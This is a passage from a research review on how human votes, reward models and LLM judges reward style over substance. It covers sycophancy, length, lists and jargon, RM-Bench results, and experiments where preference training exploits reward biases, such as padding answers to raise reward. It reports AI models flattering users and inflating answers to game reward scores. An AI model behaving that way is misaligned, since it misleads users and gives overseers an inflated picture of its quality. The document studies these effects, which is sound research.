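| Substance | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Wordiness | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

Some other traits mattered about as much as substance. Being engaging had an odds ratio of 1.31, and fitting the answer to the user's situation had 1.21. Both effects shrank only a little when Prolific controlled for substance. Answers whose confidence matched the evidence did slightly worse, with an odds ratio of 0.91. Sycophancy had almost no correlation with substance, so greater usefulness doesn't explain why people rewarded flattering answers.

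"Substance" here means an LLM judge's view of what achieved the user's goal. The figure of 1.28 therefore shows that people tend to agree with the judge, and a fluent answer with a factual error might fool both. In the imitation study described earlier, crowd workers missed a large gap in knowledge between ChatGPT and its imitators. HUMAINE's participants also had trouble separating models on trustworthiness. Petrova and colleagues report that participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but on the overall winner in only 10%.

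People don't always prefer the more substantive answer. Prolific found that reasoning models got top marks for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness, yet finished in the bottom half of the preference ranking. People seemed to find them careful but clinical.

### Why pooling votes inflates the reward for sycophancy

The table gives two figures for sycophancy, and the pooled one is much larger. About 60% of the pooled effect, measured on the regression's logarithmic scale, disappears once Prolific accounts for which models wrote the answers.

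Suppose, for example, that sycophancy has no effect on anyone's vote. A strong model beats a weak one 70% of the time because it is more useful, and it is also the more flattering one in 80% of conversations. The more flattering answer then wins 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of the votes. An analyst who pooled the votes without recording which model wrote each answer would conclude that people reward flattery, but knowing the models would reveal that the strong one won 70% of the time whether or not it was more flattering.

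Weak models that happen to be sycophantic would lower the pooled figure, although Prolific says they inflate it. If the weak model were the more flattering one in 80% of conversations, the more flattering answer would win only 38% of the votes, and pooling would hide any real reward for sycophancy. The pooled figure can be too high only if flattering models tend to win for other reasons, perhaps because the friendlier chat models are also more engaging. But Prolific also says that the models that rely on flattery are near the bottom of its ranking, so the source of the inflation is still unclear.

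The smaller figure may also be too low, because an LLM judge makes random errors when it scores sycophancy, and random errors in a score shrink its estimated effect. These errors largely average out across a model's many conversations, but they remain when an analyst compares individual conversations. The true reward probably lies between the two odds ratios.

The difference matters for training because a reward model scores answers without information about which model wrote them. If it measures usefulness poorly, it may attribute wins to sycophancy that were due to usefulness. Prolific warns that a developer who trains on pooled votes will optimise for a sycophancy bonus more than twice its real size, although it didn't train a reward model to check. A leaderboard wouldn't reveal the problem, because if every model became more flattering, their relative positions could stay the same. When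 Prolific removed the effects of sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence from its ranking, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.99 with the original.

### What people say they want

The study that found a strong reward for length used PRISM, one of the preference datasets described earlier. Before chatting with models, PRISM's participants rated the importance of seven qualities of an answer from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 90 and factuality 89, while reflecting the participant's own values averaged only 54. Each participant then held several conversations. In each, up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

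Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the stated priorities with the ratings that 1,396 participants gave to 29,347 of these opening answers. They used a program to measure twelve features of each answer. Seven were rough measures of the qualities in the survey. For example, they used the density of numbers and capitalised words to measure factuality. The survey hadn't asked about the other five, which were length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, praise, and the language of refusals and AI disclaimers.

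The regression compared answers to the same prompt and held fixed the model that wrote each answer and its position on the screen. These are some of the changes in rating associated with an increase of one standard deviation:

| Feature | Did the survey ask about it? | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Yes, as helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
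| Coherence | Yes, as fluency | +1.58 |
| Warnings and caveats | Yes, as safety | +0.05 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | No | −2.14 |

The model and the position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding the seven measures of surveyed qualities raised this to 22.6%, and adding the other five features instead raised it to 23.1%. The five features the survey didn't ask about were therefore at least as informative as the seven meant to represent people's priorities.

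The density of numbers in an answer had almost no association with how factual participants thought it was, but that density is a poor measure of factuality. Length had a clearer association, so participants may have treated longer answers as more informative. They may often have been right, but Chen and colleagues didn't check the facts in the answers. The results therefore don't show that people say they want facts but really want length.

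People do seem to reward what they say they value, as they perceive it. In another test, Chen and colleagues used other participants' opinions to estimate how strong each model was on each quality. People who gave a quality high priority rated models with a good reputation for it more highly. The average effect was 0.93 rating points, compared with 0.08 when the researchers used the text measures. The effect disappeared when they deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality. However, people's relative priorities among the seven qualities did not detectably predict how much they would reward length.

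Requests about length were more useful. In written comments after their conversations, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% asked for shorter ones. The true shares are probably higher, because the program that searched the comments missed most indirect requests. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they used only comments from earlier conversations. If we extrapolate their estimate to someone who asked for shorter answers every time, the effect is large enough to cancel the average reward for length.

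So asking users on a settings page whether they value factual answers will reveal little about how long the answers should be. Asking about length directly would work better.

### How much of a vote anyone can predict

Prolific used features of the conversation to predict which model each person would choose, and was right about 66% of the time. Several attempts to improve on this failed. An LLM judge that read both conversations, and in some trials the voter's past explanations, changed the accuracy by about a percentage point. Prolific also had a model explain some of the votes and turned its explanations into new features, such as whether an answer committed to a recommendation. These features made the predictions slightly worse when the model scored them without seeing the votes.

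Prolific connects this ceiling with the finding that a single underlying factor explains 65% of the variance in participants' answers to the five questions about each pair. Most of what participants record is therefore one overall impression. This supports the concern, raised earlier about HelpSteer2, that someone who likes an answer will rate it higher on every question. It also means that asking people to rate communication style and task performance separately does not guarantee independent judgements of the two.

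Prolific goes further and suggests that the two figures match because the 65% sets the limit on accuracy. That seems unlikely, because they measure different things. Random guessing would correctly predict 50% of decisive votes but explain none of the variance in a set of ratings. Accuracy also depends on which models face each other. Petrova and colleagues explain that HUMAINE chooses pairings with uncertain results to learn more from each vote. Pairing strong models with weak ones would make the winner easier to predict without changing how people fill in the form.

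The remaining third of votes may depend on personal taste, unmeasured qualities, or chance. Prolific plans to show the same people the same comparisons twice, which would measure how often they choose the same answer both times.

Chen and colleagues used PRISM to test whether personal information helps predict which answers people prefer. A single, simple model for everyone put 65.8% of pairs of answers in the right order. Adding the most useful personal information, such as comments from the participant's other conversations, raised this by 0.13 percentage points. Using a more flexible model for everyone, without any personal information, raised it by 1.11 points. Stated priorities gave no detectable improvement, and demographic information made the predictions worse.

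Tastes still differ between people. Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight people gave to length averaged 0.23 on a standardised scale, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If those weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers the shorter answer when the other features are equal. But participants had a median of only six conversations, which is too few to identify who those people are. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02. A developer who wants to personalise style will need to collect much more data from each user or ask them what they prefer.

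### Why the studies disagree about length

Arena and PRISM both suggest that people reward length, and HUMAINE suggests that they don't. The three studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Arena's 2024 analysis | PRISM reanalysis | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Up to mid-2024 | Late 2023 | 2025 and 2026 |
| What people judged | Conversations, often very short | Opening answers | Conversations, with a median of six turns |
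| Measure of length | Tokens | Words | An LLM judge's score for wordiness |
| Held fixed | Model strength and formatting | Prompt, model, position and eleven other features | Model strength |
| Effect on votes or ratings | Positive | Positive | Slightly negative |

The age of the models probably explains some of the difference between PRISM and HUMAINE. PRISM capped the length of answers, and the median was only 57 words. Another 50 words might well add something useful and would take a few seconds to read. Recent models write much more, and HUMAINE participants complained of walls of text and "a thesis every time". But age can't explain the whole difference, because the effect of length on Arena's ordinary chat votes was fairly stable between April and July 2025, when HUMAINE was already collecting votes. In Scale AI's 2025 data, much longer answers also won about two-thirds of the time.

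Longer conversations may make people less tolerant of long answers, because reading two long replies at every turn is tiring. PRISM offers some support for this. The effect of length fell from 5.56 rating points to 1.84 in later turns, when participants compared two answers from the same model. However, two answers from one model may also differ less in what their extra words contain, which could explain the fall instead. Prolific could test this by comparing its shortest conversations with its longest.

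How length was measured seems to explain more. Arena and PRISM count tokens or words, whereas HUMAINE relies on a judge's impression of wordiness. A judge may not call a long answer wordy if every paragraph is useful, so the score may measure padding more than length. Two of Prolific's figures suggest this. The wordiness score has a correlation of −0.02 with substance, although longer answers usually contain more. Prolific also says that only about 15% of winners were the wordier of the two, while its odds ratio implies that wordier answers were at only a slight disadvantage. Both figures can be right if the judge gave the two conversations the same wordiness score in most pairs, which would almost never happen with a word count.

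HUMAINE may therefore show that people dislike padding, while Arena and PRISM show that they like the extra information that longer answers usually contain. Prolific similarly reports that long answers win if they are long because they are complete. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, an LLM judge also preferred added detail but not repetition.

Measurement can't be the whole explanation, because *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) counted the words in answers to questions about diabetes and found no significant association with ratings of overall quality. Among the clinicians' answers, an extra 100 words was associated with an empathy rating about 0.24 points lower. Chen and colleagues found that length mattered more when the prompt was longer or the topic was controversial.

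The features each study held fixed probably explain the least. Controlling for quality can make length look unimportant, because the useful content of longer answers is then counted as quality. But HUMAINE's pooled figure for wordiness was already below 1 before Prolific controlled for model strength, and a score with almost no correlation to substance would hardly change if substance were held fixed too. PRISM's controls may still have affected the size of its result, because its text measures captured content poorly and some of the effect of good content was probably attributed to length.

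Prolific could settle much of this by adding word counts to its regression alongside the judge's scores. Outsiders can't do it, because Prolific keeps the conversations private so that developers can't train models on them. Until Prolific does, a developer shouldn't take the 0.96 as evidence that voters have no length bias, or PRISM's 5.56 as evidence that they like padding.

### Whose taste should count

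A pooled vote averages the preferences of whoever took part. Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank in a single age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. Prolific says that demographics explain only about 1% of how individuals judge, but a group difference too small to predict much about any one person's judgement can still move a model several places when the models' scores are close. Preferences about tone also differ between datasets, and *HumT DumT* (2025) reports that people's dislike of human-like language is stronger in PRISM than in data from LMSYS.

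Individual rankings look even less like the average. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for 115 of Arena's most active users. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was only 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model, but 0.43 with Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess. The same votes produced both figures, so some of the apparent disagreement comes from the method. A user could also have cast as few as 25 votes among 20 models, too few to rank the models reliably. The study shows that the overall ranking may suit some users badly, but it doesn't establish how many.

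Developers could ask experts instead. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used a dataset in which two crowd workers and two experts had judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. To avoid breaking ties, Jha looked only at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha considers the second figure a minimum, since pairs on which both groups agree internally are likely to be easier to judge.

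The experts also disagreed among themselves on 50.1% of all pairs. Replacing crowd workers with experts didn't change the ranking of the six models, because many of the differences between the two groups cancelled out. They might not cancel out in a reward model, which learns from individual labels. LLM judges aren't a neutral alternative, since the three that Jha tested agreed with the crowd 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts. Jha didn't test whether style caused any of these disagreements.

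*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) gives clearer evidence about style. Trained writers and three AI models wrote passages of fiction and creative non-fiction, each up to 450 words, in the style of 50 well-known authors. Then 28 people from leading university writing programmes and 516 college graduates without that training compared the human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

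When the models worked from a prompt with instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. Judging writing quality, experts chose the AI passage about 27% of the time and general readers about 57%. These percentages come from odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, which divide the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one and so exaggerate the gap if read as ordinary odds. The experts also agreed with one another more about writing quality, scoring 0.41 against the general readers' 0.08, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

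After Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned a version of ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the experts preferred its writing 58% of the time and general readers did 70% of the time, so the experts weren't simply opposed to AI writing. Fine-tuning removed many of the habits that had marked the earlier passages as AI writing, especially clichés, which had put off the experts but not the general readers. The prompted passages came from 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the experts' verdict on them may not apply to current models.

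A reward built from general readers' votes would therefore have given a developer no reason to remove the clichés, while one built from experts' votes would have penalised them. The experts weren't necessarily right. They had similar training and had written the human passages, although nobody judged their own, so they may have shared a taste that other readers don't. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found a similar division in judgements of short stories. A group of mostly ordinary readers cared more about readability and rich language, while a group of mostly experts gave more weight to how a story developed its theme, and a novelist might reasonably write for either.

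Experts' judgments deserve more weight where an answer can be wrong. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five doctors and ten lay people rated three models' answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. Doctors rated qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while lay people rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice. That division makes sense because a patient usually can't tell whether a dose is right, and a doctor who already understands an explanation may not notice that it is too technical. A developer who scores style and substance separately can ask doctors about accuracy and patients about clarity, whereas a single vote on the whole answer has to come from one group or the other.

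Some people might also judge an answer differently on reflection. In HUMAINE, about 17% of decisive votes went to a model that the voter had rated worse on at least one dimension. Those voters were a little less willing to use the winner again, giving it an average of 4.27 out of 5, compared with 4.52 when one model had won on all or nearly all dimensions. But they answered right after the conversation, before they could find out whether the advice worked. Cheng et al. (2026) found that sycophantic AI made people more certain they were right and more willing to keep using it, so time alone may not correct a taste for sycophancy.

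Giving people the facts before they vote might work better. *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* registers an experiment, planned for May 2026, that could test this. American adults will answer multiple-choice questions, see an AI's response to most of them and rate it out of five. Some will learn the correct answer before rating the response, and others afterwards. If people stop rewarding an AI for agreeing with their mistakes once they know the right answer, developers could make preference data less sycophantic by giving ordinary annotators the facts first. Otherwise, developers will need to do more than inform annotators.

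## Whether reward models and AI judges overvalue presentation

A reward model has to infer annotators' taste from their votes, so it could give presentation more weight than they did, even if their taste were ideal. It might also match annotators' choices perfectly and still score a fluent error above a plain correct answer, because people sometimes make that mistake too. Comparing the model's choices with people's can reveal only the first problem. Finding the second requires answers known to be right or wrong.

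### Five features, compared with people's choices

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025; accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026) compared models' preferences with people's on five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Each feature had 100 questions. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. Those for sycophancy expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and those for vagueness were about research on language technology.

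GPT-4o answered each question, and the researchers then applied the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues, described earlier, to the answers. The first rewrite strengthened the feature, the second weakened it again, and the two formed a pair. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Three of the researchers judged the pairs for vagueness, where the questions needed expertise.

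The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. They disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing.

The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, but people chose it in only 33.7%. The models scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, which suggests little preference either way, while people chose it in only 20.9%. The models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs, which is no better than guessing.

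The models did equally badly on vagueness, choosing the vaguer answer about 61% of the time. In one example, they chose an answer that mentioned objectives, data, applications and future directions but gave very little detail on any of them. People chose one that discussed particular kinds of language model. The researchers had decided in advance that vagueness was a flaw, so their own votes are weaker evidence than outsiders' votes would be. Vagueness is also arguably a fault of substance, since a vague answer contains less information.

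The researchers also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. These LLM judges chose the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. A developer who replaces a reward model with an LLM judge may therefore replace one bias with a bias toward sycophantic answers.

### Traces in the training data

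Bharadwaj and colleagues measured each feature in both answers, for example by counting tokens, and correlated the difference between the answers with which one was chosen. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's, so the reward model tended to choose the answer with more of a feature, while people had a slight tendency to choose the one with less.

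The researchers then looked for the cause in 2,500 of the Skywork pairs. When only one answer was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. The researchers treat these labels as human choices, although the collection includes OffsetBias, a dataset its creators built with the help of language models.

A reward model can overvalue a feature such as jargon even if no annotator likes it. Answers with jargon had a small advantage in the training data, perhaps because they tended to be more expert. But when answers differed only in jargon, people rejected the jargon about four times in five.

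For structure, by contrast, people chose about the same way as the reward models. The models chose the structured version in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs, and people who judged those pairs chose it about as often. Both rates are well above the 65.5% in the training data, but ordinary pairs also differ in content, which often decides the vote, while the rewritten pairs differ in little besides structure.

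### A repair that went too far on structure

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with more training data. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer, which stayed labeled as worse. They then fine-tuned the models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

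| Feature | Change in how often models chose it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on the general test RewardBench hardly changed. But only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. Models trained on length, jargon and vagueness together still chose the longer answer 45.2% of the time, compared with 33.7% for humans.

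The design of the new pairs probably explains the results for structure. GPT-4o added the feature only to losing answers, so every new pair trained the model to prefer the answer without it, and none showed a case where a list helps. The researchers mixed in 250 ordinary Arena examples to limit this effect, but the models still chose structure less often than people do.

With sycophancy, by contrast, the reward models already chose flattering answers less often than people did, and the repair widened the gap. The paper counts this as overcorrection because it uses human choices as the standard. A developer who wants less flattery than users prefer might welcome the change.

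### Plain right answers against elaborate wrong ones

RM-Bench, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, uses correctness as the standard instead. It has a right and a wrong answer for each of about 1,300 prompts covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. For chat, the researchers had GPT-4o insert factual errors into good answers, and people checked that the errors were there. For mathematics and code, they sampled answers until they had one that passed an automatic check and one that failed.

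Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt:

| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right: detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

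A reward model that rewarded only elaborate presentation would score 100% on the easy comparisons and 0% on the hard ones, while one that ignored style would do about equally well on both.

In 2024 the best reward model overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 46.6% on the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer was more elaborate than the right one. That is slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. On hard mathematics and code it scored 28.4% and 30.7%, so it chose the wrong answer about 70% of the time.

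The best reward models have since improved on that result. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, from the same developer, reports much higher scores for models trained on 26 million curated pairs. The table also includes a model that Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained on the older Skywork data.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
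| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| The same, with 14 million discarded pairs relabelled and added | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the 2024 data (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |

The first and fourth rows use the same underlying Llama model, so most of the improvement must come from the data and training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also shows that the problem persists in small models, and the last row shows the same for new models trained on old data. LLM judges can do well too. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an overall score of 91.5% for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that follows a structured evaluation procedure, close to the fourth model's 92.8%.

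The hard comparisons in RM-Bench test more than whether a reward model can ignore style. In chat, the concise right answers average 40 tokens and the wrong answers with Markdown average 489. The longer answer may contain much true and useful information along with its error. RM-Bench still counts choosing it as a mistake, which is reasonable if a wrong answer should never beat a right one. But someone who thinks useful information can outweigh a minor error would see some of these mistakes as a preference for the more complete answer.

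Liu and colleagues also tested whether separate scores solve the problem. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward rates correctness and verbosity separately, so its correctness score should distinguish right answers from wrong ones at any length. It separated them clearly only for safety, where right and wrong answers differ sharply. In mathematics and code, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, so a separate correctness score doesn't help much where the model can't recognise correct answers.

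### How little biased data it takes

In the experiment described earlier, Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of biased data. When pairs favouring lists made up 0.14% of the data, at most about 100 pairs, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 71.5%. Ten times as many pairs raised it only to 79.5%. The rest of the data contained no lists, though, and a dataset in which lists sometimes lose should be harder to bias.

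The researchers also tested existing models on their counterfactual pairs. As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emoji 87% and the one with a list 76%. The trained reward models varied more. One chose bold text 95.5% of the time but emoji only 15%, and another was almost neutral on lists. Reward models therefore don't all score decorated text higher, and which formatting they favor depends partly on their training data.

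People on Arena also favoured bold text, lists and exclamation marks, but usually less strongly than GPT-4 did. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from ordinary answers, which also differed in content.

Best-of-n selection, in which a model writes several answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward, can amplify a preference like this. Suppose a model includes a list in 30% of its answers. Among 16 answers, the chance that at least one has a list is 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or 99.7%. If the answers are otherwise equal and the reward model gives lists even a tiny bonus, the selected answer will almost always have a list.

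Zhang and colleagues found that both best-of-n selection and DPO exploited the biases they had planted. For DPO, they sampled five answers to each prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. The model already used bold text and lists often, and it used them more after training, even when the scores came from the reward model whose training data had contained no examples of either.

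### What LLM judges' scores track

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tested whether the models an LLM judge prefers are also better in ways that can be checked. They combined 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety into SOS-Bench, which has about 152,000 questions with known answers. They compared the results with those from Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 500 questions with an early GPT-4's answers.

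In one experiment, AI judges gave an overall verdict and separate verdicts on five criteria. Across the models tested, style scores correlated with overall scores at 0.999, averaged over four judges. The correlation was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. This doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts, since one general impression could have shaped every score, as it may with human annotators.

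A second experiment changed the answers themselves. Altering one important fact in every answer lowered the model's overall score by 13%, compressing the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The judge clearly penalised tone heavily, but the sarcasm affected every sentence and the error only one. The experiment also didn't test how people would judge the same changes, and most people would probably dislike an obnoxious assistant too.

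The third experiment compared models before and after preference training with DPO. All three began as the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on different examples. The table gives the changes in points:

| Fine-tuning data | Judge's score | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
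| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

The judge's score rose and world knowledge fell in all three cases. Changes in instruction following were within the margin of error, and safety improved substantially only for Magpie. A developer who looked only at the judge's score would have missed the losses in knowledge. However, the experiment used one preference dataset and small models, and the Olmo 3 results described earlier show that preference training can also improve mathematics and coding.

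None of these experiments compares the judge with people directly, but Feuer and colleagues also report correlations between leaderboards for eight leading models. Arena's human votes correlated at 0.65 with LiveBench and 0.68 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. The LLM judge's scores correlated with them at only 0.51 and 0.40. This suggests that the judge's scores reflected ability less closely than the human votes did, although eight models are too few to be confident. Feuer and colleagues caution against applying their findings to every LLM judge.

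### Favouring particular models

Models trained to score well on one reward model may also get inflated scores from others. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used five reward models to score many models' answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, then compared the scores with the models' Arena ratings. Higher-rated models generally scored higher, but some small models that had been through preference training scored above much stronger ones.

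The researchers measured the gap by converting Arena ratings into expected win rates. For example, a model rated 100 points below its opponent should win about 36% of the time. If a reward model's scores imply that it wins 80%, the mismatch is

(0.80 − 0.36) / 0.64 ≈ 0.69,

where the denominator is the larger of the two models' expected win rates. Zero means that the reward model agrees with the Arena ratings.

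One Skywork reward model had a mismatch of 0.64 when it compared GPT-4o-mini with a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that had received extra preference training, but only 0.16 for the ordinary chat version. The extra training therefore probably caused most of the inflation. The bias isn't universal, since another reward model had a mismatch of only 0.16 even for the version with extra training.

Style seems to explain part of the gap between the Skywork model's scores and Arena's ratings. In the pairs that the model labelled, emoji appeared 2.4 times as often in chosen answers as in rejected ones, and bold text 1.25 times as often. After Zhu and colleagues adjusted the scores to match Arena's ratings, both became more common in the rejected answers. Before the adjustment, lists were already slightly less common in the chosen answers, and length made almost no difference.

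Strong favouritism may also be unusual. Fein and colleagues measured how much rewards rise when an answer resembles a particular model's writing. This resemblance accounted for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, but 4% to 16% with some models. Arena's ratings reflect voters' taste in style, so they aren't a neutral standard either.

### Why a weak cue gets too much weight

Length only weakly predicts which answer people prefer, but it is always available and much easier to judge than, for example, whether a proof is correct. *Patterning in Practice* cites earlier findings that the longer answer wins 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets, and that reward models trained on such data develop a strong link between length and reward. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), an LLM annotator following a rule to prefer longer answers matched about 57% of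 human labels on both Arena and PRISM, and the rule applied to over 96% of pairs.

A simplified calculation shows how this can inflate the weight on length. Suppose annotators' preferences equal 1.0 × quality + 0.1 × length, with both measured in standard deviations, and that quality and length have a correlation of 0.4. The reward model can measure length exactly but can only estimate quality. Let v be the variance of the error in that estimate, where quality itself has a variance of 1. The linear formula that best predicts the annotators' preferences then has these weights:

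weight on estimated quality = 0.84 / (0.84 + v)

weight on length = 0.1 + 0.4v / (0.84 + v)

| Error in judging quality (v) | Weight on estimated quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.41 |

The annotators give length a weight of 0.1 in every row. A reward model that is bad at judging quality gives it three or four times as much, because length carries some information about the quality that the model can't detect. That weight is the best it can use on answers like those in its training data. The reward model goes wrong when longer answers stop being better, as when a language model learns to pad its answers.

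This would explain why the 2024 reward model did worst on hard mathematics and code, where errors are difficult to spot. It also fits the results of Skywork's later models, which were much better at recognising correct answers in both the normal and the hard comparisons.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, found a similar pattern in a benchmark where judges choose the more accurate of two descriptions of the emotions in a video. A simple regression using only the descriptions' lengths and which AI systems had written them scored 65.8 out of 100. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the video, sound and text scored 66.8. In 66% of pairs, the human label favored the system with the better overall record. In the rest, the trained judges still chose that system's description 63% to 80% of the time. Their input didn't name the systems, but a basic classifier could identify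 which system wrote a description from its wording with 99.5% accuracy.

Ranking answers by score exaggerates a preference, much as optimisation does. If 57% of people would choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers, an accurate reward model gives the longer one a slightly higher score and so ranks it first every time. Small differences in score may therefore explain some of the extreme percentages in tests with matched pairs.

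### When people want structure

A reward model's preference for structure isn't an error if readers share it. Someone resetting a router will usually find numbered steps easier to follow than a paragraph. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models and people disagreed less often about structure than about any other feature tested, 12.6% of the time. After the repair, they disagreed 17.3% of the time. That increase could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think a weaker preference for lists would have served readers better.

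A test can show that a model overvalues structure only if it includes cases where people chose the plainer answer or where the structured one is wrong. *BiasReducer* (2026) introduces Arena-StyleConflict, a set of 1,000 Arena pairs in which the voter preferred the shorter answer, and the other was at least 1.3 times as long and used at least as much Markdown. But a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would get every pair right, so developers also need to test reward models on pairs where people preferred the longer answer.

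RM-Bench's easy comparisons provide a similar check. When Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted the training data to reduce their Gemma model's bias, the model became less inclined to choose elaborate answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy rose by 14.2 points on hard comparisons, but fell by 14.0 points on easy ones and 1.5 points on normal ones.

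## What happens when models are trained on rewards that respond to style

When a reward model favors longer or friendlier responses, users see the effect only after a language model has been trained on its scores. Training can turn a slight preference into a consistent tendency, which can also appear in conversations where that style was never rewarded.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran the length-only experiment mentioned earlier in *A Long Way to Go*. They used 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models and three sets of preference data: human judgements of long answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on answers to technical questions (Stack), and AI-generated pairs of conversational replies (RLCD). Ordinary RLHF made answers longer on all three. On WebGPT, the average rose from 100 tokens to 230.

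The researchers grouped answers by length, in bands of 20 tokens, and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, improvement within bands accounted for only 2% of the total gain in reward, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. The figure was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit before training.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula:

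reward = 1 − |n/L − 1|,

where n is the number of tokens in the answer and L is a target length. An answer of exactly the target length earns 1, and one of half that length earns 0.5. Overshooting costs as much as falling short, and nothing else about the answer matters. The table shows how often each method's answers beat the starting model's, with their average length in tokens.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
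|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| RLHF with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| No RLHF, longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

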